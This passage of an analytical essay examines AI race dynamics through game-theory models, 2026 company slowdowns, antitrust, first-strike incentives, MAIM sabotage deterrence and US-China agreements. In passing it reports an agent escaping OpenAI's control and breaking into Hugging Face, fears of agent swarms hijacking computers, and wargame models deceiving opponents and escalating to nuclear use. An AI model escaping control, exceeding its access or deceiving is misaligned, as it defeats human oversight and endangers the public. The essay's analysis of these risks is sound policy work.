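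In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI teams as close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The leading companies of 2026 can compare their released systems on the same public tests, so they are probably nearer to the last column, though each may have a better system that it keeps secret. The paper's model also exaggerates the conflict between safety and success in some respects. An AI that ignores its instructions is both more dangerous and a worse product, so a developer has commercial reasons for some precautions. The teams in the model also choose once and cannot make or check an agreement.

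### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

How hard an agreement is to reach depends on what each side would do if it expected the other to comply. Suppose two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. For illustration, say each state values its own dominance at 100, a world in which both hold back at 60, life under the other's dominance at 20, and a catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of control over the AI, at 0. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

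If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do, the payoffs are as follows, with the row state's first:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **Race** | 90, 18 | 48, 48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 48 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. A promise to hold back is worth little, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word, so they need some way to punish a breach.

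If the chance of catastrophe is instead 50% when one state races and 60% when both do, the payoffs change:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Race** | 50, 10 | 24, 24 |

This is a trust dilemma. A state now does best to hold back if the other does, but it still does best to race if the other races. Neither state wants to cheat, yet both may race out of fear. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is at least 58% sure that the other will. Inspections could provide that confidence without any threat of punishment.

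With these values, the situation changes from one dilemma to the other when a lone racer's chance of catastrophe passes 40%. The threshold is lower for a state that values dominance less, falling to 14% if it values dominance at 70 rather than 100.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the same beliefs imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. It concludes that cooperation is preferable and achievable.

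A decisive advantage could produce all three dangers. A state that expects a rival to gain the power to disarm it has a reason to attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October 2026, argues that a race would also worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A state in a close race has a reason to cut back on safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A system that could overpower every foreign army could probably also overpower its own country's courts and voters. A state that really puts survival first should not value dominance much more than a secure peace, which makes the trust dilemma more likely.

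*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments require governments to recognise the danger, but not to be generous. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% will see a prisoner's dilemma, however dangerous the race really is, and will race even against a rival it trusts.

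People who want democracies to lead can accept that a race is dangerous and still object to holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He also thinks developers can make AI safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If a democracy held back while an authoritarian rival secretly kept going, the result might be a permanent dictatorship. In the trust dilemma above, fear of that outcome is enough by itself to justify racing.

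A lead might also make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, but a leader that is 1 ahead can take full precautions and still win. On this view, democracies should build a lead and then give up part of it for safety.

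I find this the best argument for trying to stay ahead, but it works only if the democratic side acts together. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts American companies only a few months apart, and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. An American company cannot use a year's lead over China to work on safety if another American company would overtake it within months. A growing lead also gives the rival state more reason to fear what comes next, and a lead does not protect against the winner's own government becoming less democratic.

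### What the companies did on their own in 2026

AI companies faced a smaller version of this problem in 2026. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that in July senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

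On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

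Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He now believes an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, to check whether they kept their safety commitments. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two steps require others to cooperate.

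His rival Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Huamani reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement the same day. But according to The Tribune, The Washington Post later noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing more advanced models.

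OpenAI paused training on its own after an agent escaped in September, and says that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, as Business Today reports in *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A company that has just lost control of an agent has strong reasons of its own to stop, so the training pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do for safety when nothing has gone wrong.

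Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

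Six weeks is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the American lead over China, by Amodei's figures. It is also nearly as long as the median leading model has stayed on top since early 2024, so it is a real sacrifice for a company with close rivals. However, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

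Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, to keep each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors, who want new models quickly. That explanation is plausible and fits the race model, in which a company can tolerate a short wait while its rivals have none, but would accept a longer one if the law imposed it on everybody. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

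### What they would do only together

The larger proposals of 30 November depend on other companies or on the law. Besides the longer wait, Amodei wants legislation that would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until their safety measures catch up. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no figures. He also argues that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

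A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared standards with limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models are doing. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

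OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. A company would say this in either a trust dilemma, where it would slow down if it knew its rivals had, or a prisoner's dilemma, where it would gain by carrying on while they slowed down. We could distinguish the two by giving a company proof that its rivals had slowed down and seeing whether it did too, but no such test has taken place.

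The statement also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has begun publishing its own results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

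Publishing such figures might even do harm, because it would show rivals how capable a company's models are, and in much of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model that kind of information raises the danger. Embedded evaluators would instead reveal whether a company is taking the precautions it promised. The model does not cover information about a rival's precautions, but in a trust dilemma that is what each side most needs. Companies that want to slow down together would therefore do well to share more about their safety measures than about their progress. They would still have to reveal some of their progress, because an agreed capability threshold only works if somebody can tell when a company has reached it.

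### The antitrust problem

American competition law may prevent companies from giving each other such assurances. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might block the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult. CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* that he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to join these conversations.

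Six days after his essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the chatbots' makers in a California federal court, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, Huamani reports in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

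The case may be hard to win on those facts, because Altman's remark that the industry needs to pace the frontier does not set a speed, a date or a limit for OpenAI. However, a vague agreement also does little for safety. An agreement helps more in a trust dilemma if companies commit to slowing down in precise terms and let each other check, but those same features make it resemble a cartel more closely.

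The plaintiffs reasonably object to letting companies decide when competition is too dangerous, since companies could also use that power to protect their profits. Their lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI less safe. Legislation or a public waiver would address much of this concern, because elected officials would set the terms and could withdraw them. But neither would bind companies in other countries, and both take time that companies a few months apart in development may not think they have.

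### Commercial motives

Some critics suspect that the companies want rules in order to hold back competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* contrasts his charge with a reply by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence over an issue once it becomes politically prominent. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small competitors, but he leaves it to a regulator to set the threshold.

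Slowing down may also save money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that each more capable model costs much more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the companies stop spending billions on an endless race. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, so it had an obvious interest in reassuring investors. Its shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, but this is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and a major index added them on the same day. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. UA.News notes that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman, and that his company profits from building AI infrastructure.

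A delay can be useful even when a company has mixed motives for it. If slowing down saves the company money, it gives up less by holding back, and an agreement to slow down is easier to keep. But outsiders should be careful about treating such a delay as proof of caution.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's strategy even on the assumption that the company is sincere. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence as well as to the top, and encouraging others to do both. If even the best practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes, that is a bad trade.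 He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts would work to some extent.

Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If a rival has released a better model by then, a longer delay would put Anthropic at a much greater disadvantage, so it would be more convincing evidence that a company will put safety before its place in the race.

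## Striking first, and deterring a strike

A holder that fears losing the race can attack its rivals' projects while it still has the means. Even a holder that prefers peace may be tempted to strike first, because it cannot be sure its rivals will leave it alone.

### When striking first pays

Suppose a holder values sole control at 1, a peace shared with its rivals at 0.8, and defeat at 0. If it strikes, it wins with probability *w* and otherwise suffers defeat, so the strike is worth *w*. If it waits, some rival strikes first with probability *q*, and for simplicity let that also mean defeat. Waiting is then worth 0.8(1 − *q*), and striking pays if

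*w* > 0.8(1 − *q*).

If each rival independently strikes with a chance of 0.1, a holder who is one of *n* has a chance of 0.9^(*n* − 1) that nobody attacks it. The threshold then falls quickly as the number of holders grows:

| Holders | Chance that some rival strikes first | Chance of winning above which striking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 72% |
| 5 | 34% | 52% |
| 10 | 61% | 31% |
| 20 | 86% | 11% |

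A holder with nine rivals would attack at odds that a holder with one rival would think reckless, even when both holders are equally greedy and each rival is equally aggressive. With nine rivals, peace probably won't last, so the holder has less to lose by giving it up.

Fear can have the same effect between two holders. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning. Each holder then does best to wait if it thinks the other's chance of attacking is below 25%, and to attack if it thinks the chance is higher. Each also knows the other is making the same calculation, so a rumour that raises one side's estimate from 20% to 30% could start a war that neither wanted.

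Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. What one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, and their reaction may leave everyone worse off. A holder might move its AI into hidden data centres only to protect it from sabotage. But its rivals would soon be unable to watch or reach the project, and might attack before the move was complete.

In the table, *w* doesn't depend on the number of rivals, but nine rivals are usually harder to beat than one. If a striker has to defeat each rival separately, with the same chance each time, it needs a 72% chance against a single rival but an 88% chance against each of nine. More holders therefore make striking more attractive mainly when one attack can disable many of them at once. A cyberattack might do that if they all relied on the same software.

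The threat of retaliation makes striking less attractive. Suppose a defeated rival has a 30% chance of hitting back so hard that the winner is no better off than the loser. Even a strike that was certain to win would then be worth only 0.7, less than the 0.72 that a holder with one rival gets by waiting. With nine rivals, the chance of such retaliation would have to be about 69% to deter a strike that was certain to win. But the threat of retaliation would also deter the rivals, which would lower *q* and make waiting safer for everyone.

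Repeated dealings deter small offences well, because a holder who hacks a rival this month can expect the rival to hack back or stop trading next month. They do less to deter a strike that would win outright, because nobody would be left able to punish the winner. Time also gives rivals more opportunities to attack. If a single rival has a 2% chance of attacking each year, its chance of attacking within 50 years is 64%. A holder who cared only about its position at the end of the 50 years would strike if it had a 29% chance of winning. For peace to last, holders have to become less likely to attack as they get used to one another.

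They could also make peace more valuable. In the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, one reader linked to a proposal for rivals to share the rapidly growing wealth that AGI might create. Someone replied that this would reduce the urge to strike first and might let a few holders jointly prevent further spread, but expected that unchecked spread would eventually give AGI to people with irrational urges to attack. The formula gives another reason to doubt that sharing would be enough among many holders, since raising the value of peace from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the threshold from 72% to about 86% for two holders, but only from 31% to 37% for ten.

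### The debate over a pivotal act

A holder might also strike first to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. This is the pivotal act that Herd originally expected the first holder to find too difficult or too frightening. A reader of his essay found a contradiction. If the first to attack probably wins, the first attack is a pivotal act, so a pivotal act can't be that hard. If a pivotal act is too hard, even a holder who attacks first and wins cannot stop somebody from building another AGI and taking its place.

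Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. If AI improves slowly, an early pivotal act is likely to be bloody, so people may put it off until weapons are more destructive and the act would be even bloodier. He accepted that the same abilities would make a pivotal act possible, but he feared that nobody would use them for a good one and that the most ruthless holder would use them instead.

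The reader is right about what would be possible, but Herd also makes a good point about who would do it. Suppose a ruthless holder values any victory at 1, while a decent holder values a victory that kills millions of people at 0.5. With one rival, the decent holder would never strike, because even certain victory would be worth less to it than waiting. With nine rivals, it would strike only if its chance of winning was above 62%, while the ruthless holder would strike at anything above 31%.

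This saves only part of Herd's original scenario, in which AGI spreads to many holders before anyone attacks. If attack is that effective, an early leader has a good chance of attacking before it has many rivals, and it doesn't need to be ruthless to do so if there would be little bloodshed. Herd later came to expect such an attempt.

Another reader thought a company was unlikely to attempt a pivotal act, because it would mean breaking into other countries' computers and perhaps hurting people. That is illegal, and AI companies mostly obey the law. The reader saw no sign that any of them was planning one. The reader thought a government was more likely to act, perhaps just to keep an adversary from becoming able to attack it. But a government would be unsure how far the adversary had got and whether an attack was necessary. The reader put the chance that the US government would stop every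 adversary's project at no more than 80%.

The same reader also opposed a pivotal act on principle, because an AI powerful enough to carry it out would probably be powerful enough to let one country or company rule the world, perhaps permanently. Herd mentions a "collective pivotal act" by a few holders with similar values in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* This would concentrate power somewhat less, but the holders would still have to trust one another while they disarmed everyone else.

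### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state may have reason to strike even if it doesn't expect an attack, because a rival that gets far enough ahead could dictate terms without one. Suppose a trailing state values shared peace at 0.8 and defeat, with or without an attack, at 0. If it believes the leader has a 60% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and using it, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. If successful sabotage would preserve the peace and failed sabotage would lead to defeat, the trailing state does better to sabotage the leader's project when it has more than a 40% chance of success.

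*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this temptation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The name plays on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being attacked.

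The threat applies only to some kinds of AI development. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the clearest example of what it should deter, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself without human researchers. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and with so little human oversight, the leader might also lose control of the resulting AI. Either outcome would endanger rivals. The leader could not easily reassure them, because nothing would force it to keep its promises once it was dominant. In the paper's example, American assurances of peaceful intentions would not comfort Russia.

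Sabotage escalates in steps, each of which gives the other side a chance to back down. A state starts with espionage to find out what its rival is doing. It can then secretly interfere with training runs, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on data centres. If none of this works, it can destroy data centres or their power supply with conventional weapons. The final step is to threaten assets unrelated to AI.

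Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are possible with current technology. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, is another name for superintelligence.) The prediction is that great powers will sabotage one another's projects whether or not anybody approves. The recommendation is to make this standoff as stable as possible, so that the threat prevents a race without causing a war. Stability has several conditions:

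- Each state knows what its rivals will do at each step, and what kinds of AI work will provoke them.
- Nobody protects its AI projects so heavily that rivals lose the ability to disrupt them.
- Data centres are far from cities, so that an attack kills few people.
- States let one another inspect their projects, and eventually rely on agreed verification more than on spies.

To meet the second condition and keep sabotage possible, Delaney notes, supporters of MAIM might advise developers not to aim for the highest of RAND's five security levels. But a foreign agency that can get into a project to sabotage it may also be able to copy the model's weights. MAIM could then prevent one state from dominating by helping several states become holders of advanced AI.

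### Objections to MAIM

Some critics doubt that a trailing state would know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the point beyond which a state carries out its threat. A rival must not be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to communicate the line clearly and see when the rival crosses it. MIRI thinks a red line at an intelligence recursion would not meet these conditions. Developers hand over research to AI gradually, so a rival could creep towards full automation without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. AI abilities also improve after training in ways that even the developers cannot fully predict, and a foreign government has to follow both changes from a distance.

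MIRI also objects that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. At first, it would therefore have to threaten something other than dangerous AI projects, such as ordinary data centres or unrelated assets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If it were faster, states could agree on an earlier red line. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't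 know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew NATO would never shoot.

These examples answer only half of the objection. A blackout or an aircraft over the border is easy to see, even if the response to it is uncertain, but an intelligence recursion may be hard to see. A company could replace its last human researchers while its buildings and electricity use stayed the same. Spies in the company might still notice, but China could misjudge their reports. Delaney observes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might be looking in the wrong place.

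Other critics doubt that sabotage would do enough. Developers keep copies of their work and can restart from the last good one. The Stuxnet worm, which secretly damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI hardware could be harder to attack if it varies in type and is spread across many sites and operators. A developer that expected attacks could also spread its training over more sites or put the sites underground. MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, and that delay alone might not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world.

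Delay may matter more than this suggests. MAIM is meant to preserve a balance, so sabotage only has to delay the leader by the length of its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months, which one or two well-timed attacks might wipe out. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that dispersing a project also takes time and money that its developer could have spent on research. But sabotage closes the gap only if the leader's own sabotage does not delay its rival just as much.

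Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a more fundamental objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state has other choices besides halting and racing. The threat applies to the most dangerous methods, so a state can switch to safer ones, and a rival that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This is a good answer if the dangerous work can be separated from the safer work. A state that could keep its profitable AI industry by giving up full automation would have a lot to lose from an attack on its data centres. But MIRI argues that AI abilities improve broadly, so a model built to write ordinary software will also be better at AI research. If the red line has to cover more of this ordinary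 work, a state keeps less of its industry by respecting it.

The most serious danger is war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage threatens military escalation, and that MAIM could become much less stable if projects grew resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, leaving a missile attack as the only remaining threat. Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes assassinating researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics. A government might also attack too early because its spies overestimated a rival's progress.

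Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A clear ladder of smaller responses would at least give it options short of war. This is a fair point, but it leaves open how much MAIM itself would add to the danger. Planning and announcing strikes on data centres could make them more likely if governments are not yet considering them, though agreed steps and limits could prevent a disaster if governments are going to attack anyway.

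Delaney estimates the odds for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgements, but they also imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, an outcome that a general forecast might not show.

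Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, given that the two are probably only months apart. If they are right, neither country needs to attack, provided both governments believe it.

Some alternatives aim to make an attack less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough to withstand a conflict, so that rivals would gain less by starting one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. MAIM, by contrast, requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Whether resilience reassures or alarms others depends on whether the project it protects is a bid for dominance,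 so it probably works best alongside the restraint Mazarr recommends. MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Those are far easier to observe than research, though stopping there would also delay many benefits of AI.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Herd compared a world with a few AGI holders to the nuclear standoff, but such a world may lack much of what has kept that standoff stable.

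Only nine states have nuclear weapons. AGI could have far more holders if open-weight models stay within months of the leaders. In the first-strike formula, the threshold falls to 34% when nine holders each have a 10% chance of attacking. The chance of each nuclear power attacking has presumably been much lower than 10%. Relations among nine governments, most of which have dealt with one another for decades, are also a poor guide to relations among hundreds of companies and private groups.

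A nuclear test shakes the ground, a missile launch shows up on satellites, and a state usually knows who has attacked it. An AI project is harder to assess from outside, and its holder could deny the damage it did, as Friederich warned. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project deters states whoever causes the loss. That is true for a state deciding whether to race, but a state that has just lost a data centre will still want to know whom to blame, and could blame the wrong country.

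MAD depends on a second-strike force: weapons that survive an attack and can be used to retaliate. Missiles on submarines are the usual example, because an attacker cannot find all of them. AGI has no obvious equivalent. A holder can easily hide copies of its model's weights, but the model needs chips to run on, and an attacker may be able to find large data centres. MAIM instead relies on destroying a threat before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China, Russia and the United States have them.

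For those states, nuclear deterrence may still work. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, since the systems that control the weapons can be cut off from outside networks. Dozens of warheads might survive. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of disabling each one. On average three would survive, and the attacker would have only a 5% chance of disabling them all. This calculation assumes that the warheads fail independently. If a single flaw in the command system could disable many at once, the attacker's chance of disabling them all could be much higher. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't help countries without nuclear weapons, or a nuclear power whose rival gains control through persuasion or wealth, where a nuclear response would seem absurd.

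The pace of change may be the greatest difference. After the Soviet Union got the bomb, the two superpowers had decades to build secure forces, set up direct communications and negotiate limits, and they still came close to war more than once. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and expect ideas about AI to adapt in the same way. But leading AI models improve substantially within months, and an arrangement that was stable for one generation of models might not be for the next. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

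### Simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied escalation by having language models play the leaders of countries. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the nations could exchange messages and take actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They ran each in a neutral setting, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

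In a newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and sometimes did so to deceive their opponent. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. No model chose to surrender or make a real concession, though some reduced the level of violence.

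The 95% figure is a reason not to let such models make military decisions, but it is very weak evidence about what human leaders would do. A language model has no family or cities to lose, and it was trained on many strategy books and war stories. It may also respond as if it is in a game, and the designer decides what counts as winning and which actions are available. There were only 21 games among three models, so a different scenario or set of instructions might give very different results. Real leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using the weapons. The simulations matter more if leaders start to rely on such models for advice, because an adviser that rarely suggests concessions could make a crisis worse even if a person makes the final decision.

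Exercises with human players are more directly relevant to MAIM. MIRI reports that in two tabletop games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both projects, but MIRI had not yet seen a game in which espionage, hacking or even physical strikes stopped AI development. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample. The players also risked nothing by attacking, and the game's designers had to guess how well sabotage would work, so the result partly reflects their assumptions.

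### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that there would be a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

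Such a channel could help in the kind of crisis that the first-strike formula describes. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that Washington had not attacked. But a government hiding an attack could give the same explanation, so the channel would work better if each side had some way to check what the other said.

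The two governments have left much of this undefined. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not specify what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance".

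Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding.

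Most public information about the understanding comes from Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". The quoted words do not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

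The meanings of "involved" and "major" are also unclear. A person who has two minutes to approve an AI system's plan is involved, but may have little real control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions people must make. Bessent did not say whether a cyberattack on a data centre would count as a major military action.

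Even a precise version of the rule would not stop a leader from ordering an obedient AI to attack, because a human would then have made the decision. It could still stop an AI system from starting a war by mistake, which would be very valuable. Neither government has publicly promised not to sabotage the other's AI projects, or said what kind of AI development would lead it to try.

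## Taking or keeping power without other people's help

Even if the United States and China keep humans in charge of their military AI, those humans could use it against their own people. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country or rule it without consent has needed many people's help, but obedient AI could do that work instead.

### Why rulers need other people

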